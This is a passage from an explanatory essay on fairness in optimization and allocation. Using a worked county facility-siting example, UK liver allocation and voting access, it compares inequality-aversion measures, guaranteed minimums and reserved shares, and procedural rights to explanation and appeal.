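| Separability | Planners can assess and compare groups within the population. |

The Gini coefficient fails on scale dependence, and the longest trip fails on transfers. Atkinson's formula fails the mirror property because it can rank two policies in opposite orders depending on whether it measures the risk of death or the chance of survival. But the claim for the Kolm-Pollak score depends partly on how the mirror property is defined. Economists had usually required a single inequality formula to treat benefits and burdens alike, and Lambert and Zheng proved in 2011 that no such formula can also give more weight to transfers among the worst off. Sheriff and Maguire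 therefore restated the property to allow one formula for burdens and a matching one for benefits.

*Measuring Environmental Inequality* (2016) found that different measures produced substantially different rankings and concluded that no single indicator can cover every concern about equity.

### The hamlet under different levels of aversion

Under the West and East plan, only the hamlet's residents travel, and they all travel 20 miles, so α is 20 ÷ 400 = 0.05. Keeping α at that value gives these scores, in miles:

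| Inequality aversion (ε) | West and East | West and the hamlet | East and the hamlet | Residents the hamlet needs to get a site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 0.60 | 1.11 | 1.80 | 556 |
| −0.5 | 0.77 | 1.14 | 1.83 | 445 |
| −1 | 1.01 | 1.16 | 1.85 | 349 |
| −2 | 1.75 | 1.22 | 1.91 | 203 |
| No limit (the maximum) | 20 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The hamlet is still unserved at −1 but is served at −2. The change happens near −1.29, well inside the usual range. At −1, a 20-mile trip adds 10.6 times as much to the sum as a 3-mile trip, less than the 12.3 times needed to offset East's larger population. At −2, it adds 18.3 times as much. Unlike the p-center model, the score also distinguishes between the two plans that serve the hamlet, giving a better result to the one that leaves fewer people travelling.

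The last column shows the limit of this protection. The formula gives each long trip more weight, but it still multiplies that weight by the number of people who make the trip. A hamlet of 200 loses even at −2, and a hamlet with one resident would need an aversion of about −9.3 to win, or a stronger one if East were larger. At any finite aversion the county picks, a small enough group can still lose. The same is true of alpha-fairness and squared distances. Minimizing the longest trip, leximin and the p-centdian mixture avoid this problem because each includes a term that does not depend on how many people are worst off.

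Averaging within groups also removes the effect of headcount. Zhang, Esmaeili and Morgenstern (2025), in *Welfare-Centric Clustering*, study an objective that adds up group averages, which gives each person a weight of one divided by the size of their group. If only distance matters, the West and East plan scores 20 and either plan that gives the hamlet a site scores 3, no matter how few people live in the hamlet. But the result then depends on how people are divided into groups. If the county counted East as seven neighborhoods, leaving them without a site would score 7 × 3 = 21, and East would get its site back.

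The outcome depends on the formula as well as the level of aversion. At an aversion of −1, Sheriff and Maguire's version of Atkinson's formula is equivalent to squaring the distances. It gives the hamlet the site, but the Kolm-Pollak score at the same aversion, with α at 0.05, does not.

Another problem is that the scaling factor α depends on the plan. It is 0.05 for West and East but 1/3 for West and the hamlet. Horton and colleagues recommend estimating α from the current sites, solving the model, recalculating α from the solution, and solving again if the two values differ much. Suppose the county wants an aversion of −1. If its current sites are in West and East, the model keeps them there and α stays at 0.05. If they are in West and the hamlet, α starts at 1/3. West and East then scores worse than the existing plan, at 9.60 against 1.48, so the hamlet keeps its site and α stays at 1/3.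 Two counties with the same residents, roads and stated aversion would therefore choose different plans because their current sites differ.

Large cities seem much less vulnerable. Horton and colleagues relocated polling sites in models of five cities, with a target aversion of −2. The first solution reflected an actual aversion between −0.55 and −1.56, but the second was within 0.02 of the target in every city, and the two solutions' scores never differed by more than 1%. A small county could avoid the problem by choosing κ directly, which means deciding what percentage worse each extra mile is than the last. The hamlet would get the site at any percentage above about 6.7%.

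### Who should choose the number

Maguire and Sheriff argue in *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis* (2011) that ranking distributions is a value judgment and should reflect society's views, not those of the technical staff who prepare the analysis. Both were economists at the US Environmental Protection Agency, so this limit applied to their own role.

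Analysts often report results for several values of inequality aversion and hope that the ranking stays the same. It did in Sheriff and Maguire's study of a proposed federal rule on formaldehyde in wood products. The average risk of fatal cancer was 1.22 per million before the rule, and its equally distributed equivalent was 1.35. Stricter limits reduced both the average risk and the inequality within every racial and income group, so the main findings held at aversions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The county's ranking does depend on the value chosen, because the plan with the shortest average trip also has the longest single trip.

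Research on people's attitudes doesn't give a clear answer either. Sheriff and Maguire call the useful range of aversion an open question. The only study they found that looked at an environmental good, a hypothetical cleanup program, estimated a mean aversion of 0.72 and a median of 2.8. With α at 0.05, the county would leave out the hamlet if it used the mean and serve it if it used the median.

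Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, asked Americans seven times to choose between two health programs. Program A always gave the richest fifth of the population seven more healthy years and the poorest fifth three. Program B always gave the richest fifth three years, while its benefit to the poorest fifth fell from eight years in the first question to two in the last. The median respondent valued a gain six to seven times as highly when it went to the poorest fifth as when it went to the richest.

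The responses behind that median were deeply split. Of the 440 people whose answers fitted a consistent pattern, 154 chose Program B every time, including in the last question, where it gave both groups less than Program A. Another 132 chose Program A every time, even when Program B offered more healthy years in total and gave most of them to the poor. Only 1.4% of respondents simply maximized total health. Some of the people at the extremes may have clicked the same answer seven times without much thought, although the survey company removed the fastest respondents. More than half of the original 965 gave inconsistent answers and were excluded from the analysis. It would be hard to tell the hamlet or East that this median represents the public's view.

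*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) proposes letting the degree of inequality aversion depend on the outcomes instead of fixing one value in advance for every case. Someone still has to choose the rule by which it varies.

Part of the choice is factual, since even a maximizer should count the full harm of a long trip. The rest is the moral question of how much more the same harm matters when it falls on someone who is badly off. If an analyst uses a single ε for both, readers can't tell whether a critic disputes the evidence or the values. Sheriff and Maguire's derivation gives ε a third meaning, which is how much a self-interested chooser dislikes risk.

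Once the county board knows that the switch comes at −1.29, choosing a number amounts to choosing a plan, and a member who wants the site in East can argue for −1. The board could instead settle on a value before anyone runs the model and use it for clinics, polling places and bus stops. This would make its decisions more consistent, but it would also bind the board to results it may not want. If the board chose −2 and the hamlet's population then fell to 200, the site would go back to East.

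## The case for guaranteed minimums and reserved shares

If the county forbids trips of more than 10 miles, the hamlet gets a site whether 300 people live there or only one. The limit is a constraint, so the number of people in East makes no difference. People who favor guarantees think some claims should work this way, so that a planner must meet them even if they don't outweigh anyone else's.

### Rights and equal citizenship

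The philosopher Robert Nozick defended this structure in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A government that treated rights violations as one more harm to minimize could punish an innocent man to calm a mob that would otherwise violate more rights than the punishment would. Nozick thought rights rule out such an act altogether, and he called them side constraints.

This structure suits allocation better than Nozick's own list of rights does. He defended rights against force, theft and fraud, but no right to services at other people's expense, so he wouldn't have thought the county owed the hamlet a clinic. Ronald Dworkin, who described rights as trumps over collective goals, based them on a government's duty to treat its citizens with equal concern and respect. That duty could support a right to services, but a maximizer will answer that counting every resident's miles equally already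 shows equal concern.

Elizabeth Anderson is more definite in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). She argues that a democracy should guarantee all its citizens effective access to whatever they need to stand as equals in it. This requires a minimum level of access, not equal shares. If the hamlet's residents travel 9 miles to vote and East's travel none, they have no complaint on this ground as long as they can all get there. If 20 miles keeps them from voting, they are no longer full members of the electorate, and a short average trip for everyone else doesn't justify that.

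The case for guaranteed minimums is strong for polling places but much weaker for libraries. It also depends on keeping the list of guarantees short. If a county guarantees a minimum of every service, the guarantees all draw on the same budget, and someone still has to weigh them against each other.

### Fair chances

A threshold doesn't help when there is one donor liver and two people who will die without it. The philosopher John Broome addresses such cases in *Fairness* (1990). He separates claims, which are duties owed to a particular person, from other reasons for giving that person something. Fairness, in his view, means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When a good can't be divided, two people with equal claims can still receive an equal chance of it, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for the good itself.

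Broome's example is a mission that will probably kill whoever goes on it. One candidate has talents that make success more likely, which is a reason to send her. But her talents don't weaken her claim to stay alive, so sending her without holding a lottery is unfair. Broome accepts that the mission may be important enough to justify the unfairness. This makes his view more moderate than Taurek's, which gives numbers no weight.

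Defenders of guaranteed minimums and reserved shares disagree with maximizers about whether a larger benefit gives a person a stronger claim. If a patient who would gain ten years has a stronger claim than one who would gain five, ranking by benefit is fair. If the extra years are a reason to choose the first patient but don't strengthen that patient's claim, ranking by benefit may still be right, but it denies the second patient a fair chance.

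The county could hold a draw for its second site. If every resident of East and the hamlet had one ticket, the hamlet would have a 7.5% chance of winning (300 ÷ 4,000), and a loss would last for decades because the building will stand that long. Over 20 draws the hamlet would win 1.5 times on average, but it would still have a 21% chance of never winning (0.925²⁰). Lotteries work better for goods that are allocated hundreds of times a year, because each group's share of the wins then comes close to its share of the tickets.

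### Writing a guarantee into a model

A maximum distance is the easiest guarantee to write. To cap trips at $D$ miles, the analyst adds one line to the p-median model:

$$x_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad d_{ij} > D$$

Some laws contain such a cap. Under the South Carolina Code of Laws' *Pooling precincts in municipal elections* (2017), a town may combine precincts at one voting place only if that place is within three miles of the nearest part of each precinct. Any precinct with 500 or more registered voters in the town must have its own voting place. This second rule protects large precincts, so a place the size of the hamlet would have to rely on the three-mile limit.

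Other guarantees set a minimum level of service. Spence, Cañedo and Nazzal (2024) describe a Georgia law that requires at least one voting booth for each 250 electors in a precinct "or fraction thereof". Rounding up favors small precincts, since one with 300 electors gets two booths. But officials may depart from the ratio if they find "relevant factors", so the minimum depends on their judgment.

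A reserved share sets aside part of the supply for a group, and the group's members then compete only with each other.

A rule that computer scientists call fair k-median minimizes the average distance of whichever group has the worst one. (Their k is the p of the p-median model.) If $a_{ig}$ is the number of members of group $g$ at place $i$, and $n_g$ is the size of the group, the model is

$$\text{minimize} \quad z \qquad \text{subject to} \quad z \ge \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_i\sum_j a_{ig}\,d_{ij}\,x_{ij} \ \text{for every group } g$$

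together with the p-median constraints. The rule promises nobody a particular distance, but it stops the planner from trading away the worst-placed group's average for gains elsewhere. The analyst can turn it into a guarantee by fixing $z$ at, say, 10 miles and minimizing the total instead.

As with adding up group averages, the result depends on how the county draws the groups. If each settlement is a group, the hamlet gets a site. If the county combines East and the hamlet into one eastern district of 4,000 people, the district's average is 1.5 miles when East has the site and about 2.8 when the hamlet has it. The sites then go to West and East again, and the district's average hides the hamlet's long trips. *Measuring and mitigating voting access disparities* (2022), a study of race and polling locations in Florida and North Carolina, draws on research into fair clustering of this kind.

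### What a 10-mile cap costs

An analyst can measure how much travel a guarantee adds by solving the model with and without it and taking the difference. The county's best plan requires 6,000 person-miles without a cap and 11,100 with a 10-mile cap, so the guarantee adds 5,100 person-miles, or 0.51 miles per resident.

The extra 0.51 miles is an average that no resident experiences. Each of East's 3,700 residents travels 3 miles more and each of the hamlet's 300 travels 20 miles less, so the county adds 1.85 miles of travel for every mile it removes. A board that sees only the average could badly misjudge who has to travel farther.

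The price doesn't change smoothly with the cap. If sites can go only in the three settlements, there are just three possibilities:

| Maximum trip | Best plan | Person-miles | Price of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 miles or more | West and East | 6,000 | None |
| 3 miles to just under 20 | West and the hamlet | 11,100 | 5,100 person-miles |
| Under 3 miles | Impossible with two sites | n/a | A third site, at $600,000 |

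The plan would be the same whether the board chose 8 miles or 12. This is an advantage over the Kolm-Pollak score, where the hamlet's site depended on whether the aversion was above or below −1.29. A model with hundreds of places would have many more points at which the plan changes, though, and some would probably fall within the range under debate.

A distance cap can work badly if sites can also go along the roads, because Hakimi's proof that settlements are always good enough no longer holds. Under a 19-mile cap, the best plan puts one site in West and the other a mile outside East on the road to the hamlet. All 3,700 people in East then travel a mile so that 300 can travel 19 miles instead of 20. The plan meets the guarantee, but it adds 3,400 person-miles in total and barely helps the hamlet. A 10-mile cap prevents this, because any site within 10 miles of the hamlet is at least 10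 miles from the other two settlements.

### A reserved share of donor livers

The UK has reserved livers for a small group of patients since March 2018. Livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria go first to emergencies and a few other priority groups. Most of the rest go to the adult with the highest predicted benefit, meaning expected survival with that liver minus expected survival without a transplant. Patients with variant syndromes, which are less common conditions that can justify a transplant without the usual signs of liver failure, have a separate list.

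Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a computer makes a random draw for each liver that reaches this stage, with a 90% chance of selecting the main list and a 10% chance of selecting the variant-syndrome list. Patients on the variant-syndrome list are ranked by how long they have waited, without regard to predicted benefit. The policy bases the 10% on these patients' share of new registrations over a year and provides for regular reviews.

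That reason is close to Broome's idea of proportional satisfaction, with each registration treated as an equal claim. It justifies the size of the reserved share but not the decision to have one. The share probably exists because the benefit score relies heavily on blood tests and other signs of liver failure, which may miss what makes a variant syndrome serious. If so, the share makes up for a flaw in the score.

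NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives the counts up to September 2025, and adding up its yearly figures makes a comparison possible:

| Over 90 months | Variant-syndrome patients | All patients | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New adult registrations, excluding emergencies | 529 | 7,194 | 7.4% |
| Livers drawn for each list | 491 | 4,910 | 10.0% |
| Transplants from named offers on the two lists | 209 | 2,598 | 8.0% |
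| All non-emergency adult transplants of these livers | 277 | 3,712 | 7.5% |

The draw gave these patients more than their share of livers, but they ended up with almost exactly their share of transplants. On the variant-syndrome list, 418 of the 491 livers were offered to a named patient, and surgeons transplanted 209 of those, or 50%. On the main list they transplanted 2,389 of 3,999, or 60%. Perhaps surgeons are choosier for patients who can safely wait, or the variant-syndrome list is so short that a good match is harder to find. That list also accepts only patients within 10 kg of the donor's weight, compared with 20 kg on the main list. A liver that every named patient's center declines can still go to a fast-track round open to other patients, and the last row of the table includes those transplants.

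The match was close over the 90 months as a whole, but it varied within that period. Variant-syndrome patients made up 8.7% of adult registrations in the year before the scheme, 4.7% in 2020/21 and 9.7% in 2024/25, while the draw stayed at 10%. The results also vary by chance. In a year with 650 livers, the draw would select the smaller list about 65 times, but 50 or 80 wouldn't be surprising. A planner who wanted a firmer guarantee could reserve every tenth liver instead, though doctors might then be able to predict which list came next.

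Estimating how many years of life would be lost by reserving this share would take two runs, as with the cap. The second run would have to rank variant-syndrome patients by predicted benefit, so its result would mean little if the score predicts their benefit poorly.

### What "most voters" leaves open

A guarantee can leave out a small group as easily as an average can. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Improving the Voter Experience* cites a 2016 survey in which 92% of American voters reported waiting 30 minutes or less. That result would have met a national guarantee that 90% of voters wait no more than 30 minutes, even though lines at a small group of polling places could last more than an hour.

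The wait limit in Schmidt and colleagues' polling consolidation model could be read as that sort of promise, since their summary applies it only to "most voters". If the limit applied to a county as a whole and "most" meant 95%, the plan would pass even if all 300 voters in the hamlet waited two hours, because they are only 3% of the county's voters.

The equations are stricter than the summary. Schmidt and colleagues apply the limit to each polling place separately, and they do so for the sake of equity. In their worked example, the chance that a voter waits more than 30 minutes can be at most 5% at any location:

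$$P(w_j > 30) \le 0.05 \quad \text{for every polling place } j$$

The exceptions therefore can't be concentrated at one polling place. They could still be concentrated at one time of day, such as a rush before work, because the formula assumes that voters arrive at a steady rate.

Distance has no such protection in the objective, which multiplies each district's total extra miles by its population. Only increases over the current travel distance are counted. If the hamlet's voters already travel 20 miles to vote in East, keeping that arrangement adds nothing to the score. The current assignment always scores zero and is optimal whenever it meets the constraints. The model can limit the harm from closing polling places, but it won't correct an existing injustice.

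The wait limit, though meant to protect voters, can also force a polling place to close. Schmidt and colleagues imagine two districts with five voters arriving per minute in each, and ten machines to divide between them. One line for ten machines moves more smoothly than two lines for five machines each, so merging the polling places can meet a limit that separate ones would break. They report a 9.4% chance of a long wait with separate sites and 2.2% with a merged one. These figures seem to leave out a factor in their own formula. With it included, the chances are about 47% and 22%, both over the limit. The effect still appears if each machine serves 1.015 voters per minute instead of 1.005. The chances are then about 10% and 1%, so only the merged site meets the limit and one district loses its polling place.

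### When guarantees fail

Sometimes no plan can meet the guarantee. If the county had a second hamlet, 20 miles from everyone else, two sites could not put all four settlements within 10 miles of a site. The solver would report that the problem is infeasible and return no plan. Schmidt and colleagues prove that even checking whether any plan meets their constraints is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

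An infeasible result at least forces the county to find more money or admit that it can't keep its promise. A maximizing model would have produced a plan without revealing the problem. The analyst could also replace the cap with a penalty for each mile over 10, so that the solver always returns a plan. But that plan can still leave a small enough group with long trips, because their penalties add little to the total, and the guarantee was supposed to prevent this. A better fallback is to minimize the longest trip first and total travel second.

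The burden a guarantee places on everyone else is a harder problem. If one person lived in the hamlet, a 10-mile cap would add 11,080 person-miles to spare that person a 20-mile trip. Defenders can reply that the county owes people access to a service, not a building, and that a van or a postal ballot might provide that access with a much smaller burden. They can also limit how large a burden the guarantee may impose. *Efficient, Fast, and Fair Voting Through Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2025) describes a method that first finds the cheapest plan for equipping polling places, then searches plans within a somewhat higher budget for short waits and small differences between locations. This makes the guarantee conditional on a budget, which is easier to accept for a clinic than for the right to vote. Even Nozick left open whether side constraints hold when respecting them would lead to catastrophe.

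A guarantee may also be too weak to matter, like the 19-mile cap. Once a plan meets the minimum, the constraint does nothing to improve service further, so a weak minimum can become the standard level of service. The county could combine a cap with an objective that penalizes inequality, so that long trips within the limit still count heavily. It would also need to review the numbers, as the NHS policy requires for its 10% share.

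Finally, guaranteed minimums and reserved shares usually leave someone worse off. East's residents lose their site under the 10-mile cap, but the same cap protects them, and their new trip is only 3 miles. This is a good defense when the guarantee covers everybody. It is less convincing for a reserved share, because a patient on the main list who misses a liver through the draw may die waiting. Rules that limit gaps carry a different risk, because a county that promised similar waits everywhere could comply by removing machines from its fastest polling places. A 30-minute maximum doesn't reward this, since lengthening one line doesn't by itself shorten another.

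## The case for public reasons and the right to challenge

A guarantee requires choosing a number, such as the county's 10-mile cap. So does an objective that penalizes inequality, and even maximizing requires deciding how bad a long trip is. People who agree on every fact about the county can still disagree about these numbers. Another formula won't resolve this, because they would disagree about that too. Some people conclude that the county should focus less on finding the right formula and more on how it makes the decision.

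In *Accountability for reasonableness*, the philosopher Norman Daniels (2000) notes that reasonable people differ over how much priority health care should give the worst off, and over whether benefits to different people can be added together at all. Some countries set up national commissions to write principles for rationing care, but the principles proved too general to decide actual cases. Daniels thinks people who can't agree on a principle may still agree on a fair process and accept its results.

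People can accept a decision as legitimate without thinking it correct. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares this to a fair trial, where someone can accept a "not guilty" verdict as legitimate and still think the jury got it wrong. A hamlet resident could likewise believe that the county chose the wrong plan but had the authority to choose it.

### Four conditions for a fair process

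Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin call their account of such a process "accountability for reasonableness". Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, set out four conditions:

- Publicity: decision makers disclose the grounds for a decision as well as the decision. The county would have to say that it chose West and East because that plan has the shortest average trip.
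- Relevance: the reasons are ones that the people affected can agree are relevant. "More people live in East" passes, even if hamlet residents think it should count for less. "The board's chair lives in East" doesn't.
- Appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the decision makers can revise it in light of new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the other three conditions hold. Otherwise the county could promise to hear objections and never get around to it.

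The board doesn't have to settle its principles in advance. Daniels expects decision makers to develop their reasons as they face real cases. If the county gave the hamlet a polling place because 20 miles is too far to travel to vote, it would later have to explain why 20 miles is acceptable for a clinic. The drawback, which worries maximizers, is that people will pick their reasons after they know who benefits. The relevance condition only partly prevents this, because people can find a respectable reason for almost any plan.

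Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, makes two objections. The first is that cost-effectiveness counts as a relevant reason, so a health service could meet all four conditions and still keep sacrificing a few people's large claims to many people's small ones. The second is that decision makers weigh a long list of relevant reasons by intuition, which nobody else can check, so vested interests can steer the result unnoticed. Rid also argues that the four conditions must be specified further before they amount to a fair process.

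Badano's first objection seems right. The county could publish its reasons, listen to the hamlet and still choose West and East every time. Anyone who thinks access to voting is a right should therefore want a guarantee as well as a fair process. The second objection is easier to meet when the decision comes from a mathematical model, because the weights in a model have to be explicit numbers, but this only helps if people outside the county can find them.

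### Value choices inside a model

Laufer and colleagues find value choices at every stage of building and using a model, not only in its objective function. One of their examples is a city that wants good transportation on a limited budget. It could contract with private companies, which maximize profit subject to a required minimum level of service in poor neighborhoods, or have a public agency maximize access subject to a budget. Both arrangements include access and cost, but only the agency has a reason to provide more than the minimum.

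Choosing which options to consider is also a value choice, and so is deciding how an organization divides a problem. Suppose the county chooses clinic sites based on existing bus routes, and the transit agency then plans its routes around those clinics. Each plan could be optimal given its assumptions, and the hamlet could still end up with neither a clinic nor a bus.

The solver's stopping rule can also affect who is served. Laufer and colleagues warn against using approximate solutions without saying how far they might be from the best one. Suppose residents of a large region travel a million person-miles in total, and the solver may stop within 1% of the best total. That tolerance is 10,000 person-miles, and the hamlet's trips total only 6,000, so the solver could leave out the hamlet even if the best plan served it.

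Laufer and colleagues suggest that analysts document their optimization models, as machine learning researchers have begun to do for datasets and trained models. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) go further and argue that a predictive optimization system is illegitimate unless its developer can show otherwise. By "predictive optimization" they mean using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight prominent systems, and found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all of them, including predicting the wrong thing, rewarding people who game the system and giving people no adequate way to contest a decision. They provide 27 questions for developers to answer when justifying a system.

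A siting model falls outside this definition because it doesn't predict anything about individuals. Some of the seven flaws, such as the limits on predicting how a person's life will go, hardly apply to road distances. But the argument about who should have to justify a system applies well. The county has the model, the data and the staff, while a hamlet resident would have to reconstruct the plan before trying to prove it unfair.

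### What the county should publish

For a decision to be contestable, Wang and colleagues say, people need an explanation of the outcome, access to the data about them and details of the model. For the county's siting plan, all of this fits on a page:

| Item | The county's statement |
|---|---|
| Objective | Make total one-way travel as small as possible, in person-miles. Every resident counts once, and every mile counts the same. |
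| Time horizon | This year's population. We made no forecast, although the buildings should last for decades. |
| Constraints | Two sites, because each costs $600,000 and we have $1.2 million. Sites only in West, East or the hamlet. No limit on the length of a trip. |
| Missing from the data | Seasonal workers, who has a car, and how many people stay home because of the distance. |
| Outcomes by group | West (6,000 residents) and East (3,700): 0 miles. The hamlet (300): 20 miles, the longest trip. The mean is 0.60 miles. |
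| Rejected plans | West and the hamlet: 11,100 person-miles, with East's residents travelling 3 miles. East and the hamlet: 18,000, with West's residents travelling 3 miles. All three places: no travel, but $600,000 over budget. |
| What would move the second site to the hamlet | Any one of these: more than 555 people in the hamlet; fewer than 2,000 in East; counting each hamlet resident more than 1.85 times; evidence that a 20-mile trip is more than 12.3 times as bad as a 3-mile one; a limit on trips of at least 3 but less than 20 miles. |

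A hamlet resident who wants the site can use the last row to decide which figure to challenge. The hamlet would need another 256 people, so disputing the headcount is unlikely to help unless the county missed a large group of seasonal workers. She has a better chance of challenging the figure of 12.3, and could ask an existing clinic how often patients who live 20 miles away miss appointments, compared with patients who live 3 miles away. The weight of 1.85 is a question of values. She can ask each board member in public whether a hamlet resident should count for nearly twice as much as anyone else, and the members who say no will have to give a reason.

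Her best argument may be about the constraints, because the county only considered where to put up buildings. If the service is a clinic and patients can choose their day, staff from East could work in the hamlet's village hall every Wednesday. Nobody in the county would have to travel for an appointment, and the county would have to rent a room and have staff drive there once a week. This wouldn't work for a polling place, which everyone needs on the same day.

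### Re-running the planner

The county could publish an accurate-looking statement and use a different model. An auditor can check by changing one input at a time and comparing the resulting plan with the one that the published objective implies:

| Change to the inputs | Sites the published objective implies |
|---|---|
| None | West and East |
| 550 residents in the hamlet | West and East |
| 560 residents in the hamlet | West and the hamlet |
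| Each hamlet resident counts double | West and the hamlet |
| 10-mile limit on trips | West and the hamlet |
| East and the hamlet swap names | West and East, at the same points on the map |

If the site stays in East when the hamlet has 560 residents, the planner is using some other objective or a constraint that the county hasn't disclosed. If swapping the names changes the plan, something about the names is affecting the result. With hundreds of places, the auditor couldn't work out the right answers by hand, but could build a second model from the published statement and compare its plans with the planner's.

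The auditor can run these tests without the planner's code, but needs to be able to submit altered inputs to the version the county uses, as many times as necessary. Finding a group that is missing from the data takes more access, because a planner whose data omits the hamlet will pass every test that doesn't include it. The auditor would have to compare the county's file with a census or a map. Records of earlier runs would also help, since an analyst might have tried five objectives and kept the one that produced the plan the board wanted.

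Even limited access to a scoring system can help patients discover whom it disadvantages, as happened with the score that ranks patients for donor livers in the UK. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe a 31-year-old patient who asked the National Health Service (NHS) how the score worked and was repeatedly told that she wouldn't understand. She then found a web app, built by a surgeon and his team, that calculates the score, and used it to discover that the score put younger patients at a disadvantage.

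Another fault, which affected patients with cancer, was harder to find. Narayanan and colleagues say it wasn't obvious from the formula and that detecting it required simulating a whole population of patients. To find faults like this, an auditor needs realistic data on many people, and a very small group may have too few cases to support a firm conclusion.

### An appeals panel for liver patients

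UK liver patients have one working route of appeal. To join the national waiting list, a patient normally has to meet standard criteria, which don't cover every rare or complicated illness. Since January 2011, transplant centers have been able to apply to the National Appeals Panel to list a patient who falls outside the criteria.

Each of the UK's seven liver transplant centers has one vote on the panel, but the center that brings the appeal can't vote on it. An appeal succeeds if it gets four votes. The patient should have a better than 50% chance of surviving five years with an acceptable quality of life after a transplant. The patient should also be someone who, without a transplant, would have either a more than 9% chance of dying of liver disease within a year or a poor quality of life that a transplant would probably improve. The panel decides ordinary cases within five working days,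 and centers must respond to the most urgent ones within 12 hours.

Between 2011 and 2020 the panel received 149 appeals and approved 128, or 86%. It declined 19, mostly from patients with cancer, and centers withdrew two. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 received a transplant, and 98% of those recipients were alive after one year and 90% after five, compared with about 95% and 83% for adults who have a planned first transplant for a standard reason. These results suggest that the ordinary criteria alone would have turned away many people who could benefit, but they don't prove that the criteria are too strict, because the approved patients were carefully selected.

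The panel meets several of Daniels and Sabin's conditions. It has stated criteria, so a center knows what it must show, and it will reconsider a case if there is new information. It is less independent than a court because the centers that vote have their own patients who need livers. The chair doesn't vote, but normally also chairs the group that writes the listing criteria. Patients also depend on their doctors to bring the appeal.

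The panel reviews only admission to the list. A patient it admits is subject to the same allocation rules as everyone else. The 31-year-old found that she couldn't appeal against the score and her doctors couldn't override it. Someone whose score always places them near the bottom can therefore win an appeal to join the list and still never receive an offer. Of the 23 approved adults who didn't get a transplant, ten became too ill while waiting and two died before a liver was available.

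### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have a legal or similarly serious effect on someone. That person can generally give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. They are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a woman in Austria who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check was owed an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data. The court said it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the last row of the county's statement.

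Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a decision that seriously affects someone relies on a "high-risk" AI system. These include systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential services, including health care. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed the main duties for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. People may find it hard to rely on Article 86 before then, because it applies only if a system counts as high-risk.

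The UK's own version of the data protection rules took effect in February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organizations can now make more kinds of decision by computer alone, but they must tell the person affected, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if asked. These rights apply only if no human was meaningfully involved. The liver score might fall outside them, since surgeons decide whether to accept each organ.

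None of these rights would help the hamlet much, because they concern decisions about individuals and a siting plan is a decision about places. British public law is more useful. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court held that a London council had consulted unlawfully on cuts to council tax support, partly because it hadn't told residents about the alternatives it had rejected. A hamlet of 300 could also probably find the 30 voters needed under the Representation of the People Act 1983 to ask the Electoral Commission to reconsider a council's choice of polling place, and the Commission can order a change.

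The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of an automated decision. The Constitution does protect people who stand to lose certain benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required officials to give welfare recipients reasons and a hearing before cutting off their payments. But under *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), a policy that affects many people doesn't entitle each of them to a hearing. A siting plan is probably such a policy, so the hamlet would have to rely on public records laws, open meetings and elections. From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or health care, to explain those decisions on request. In most cases, the businesses will also have to offer an opt-out or a human appeal. The rules don't cover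 county governments.

### Gaming, delay and being outvoted

One objection to disclosure is that people will game a rule once they know it. Wang and colleagues mention a proposal to allocate kidneys in the US by how long each patient would live after a transplant. It would have favored people whose kidneys failed at a younger age, giving patients less reason to protect their kidneys. This is partly why the proposal was unsuccessful. The risk depends on which inputs people control. One tool for predicting reoffending asks defendants whether they agree with statements about violence, and they can easily work out what to answer. The hamlet can't fake a 20-mile road, and the county would surely notice if its reported population rose from 300 to 556. Secrecy also tends to leave gaming to people with inside knowledge. It is usually better to publish the rule and check the inputs.

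A few months of argument matter little for a building that will stand for decades, but delay is more serious when lives are at stake. Narayanan and colleagues praise the public process that produced the current US kidney algorithm, but it took ten years, and a far worse system stayed in place the whole time. An agency can limit this harm by adopting the better rule provisionally and hearing challenges while it is in use. Appeals by individuals can be much faster, as with the panel's 12-hour deadline. There is no time for a hearing once a liver becomes available, but a patient who has been waiting for months could challenge their score before then.

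Appeals also cost money. Wang and colleagues argue that once developers pay for proper explanations and reviews, much of the promised saving from automation disappears. That is a good reason to include the cost of appeals when comparing an automated system with the alternatives, but not to leave appeals out of the system.

The last objection is that a small group can be outnumbered in a consultation, just as it is in an objective that sums over everyone. If residents respond at equal rates, the county will hear from about twelve people in East for every one in the hamlet. Unequal influence can skew the result further, which was an issue in the 2017 dispute over Boston's school start times. Representation helps a little, but one seat for the hamlet may not be enough. Daniels cites a study of two committees on new medical technologies, in which the single lay member of the cardiac committee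 was less effective than the three on the cancer committee.

An appeal depends on its argument rather than on how many people make it, but someone has to be obliged to respond. In 2015, three years before the liver score came into use, a patient group warned through official channels that the score would undervalue younger patients because it counted only the first five years after a transplant. The NHS introduced the score anyway, and kept the five-year limit when it revised the score in 2022 to correct the fault affecting cancer patients. The patient group could read the proposal and object to it, but nobody had to change the score or explain why not. The county could avoid this by answering every objection in writing and letting an outside body send the plan back if an answer is inadequate.

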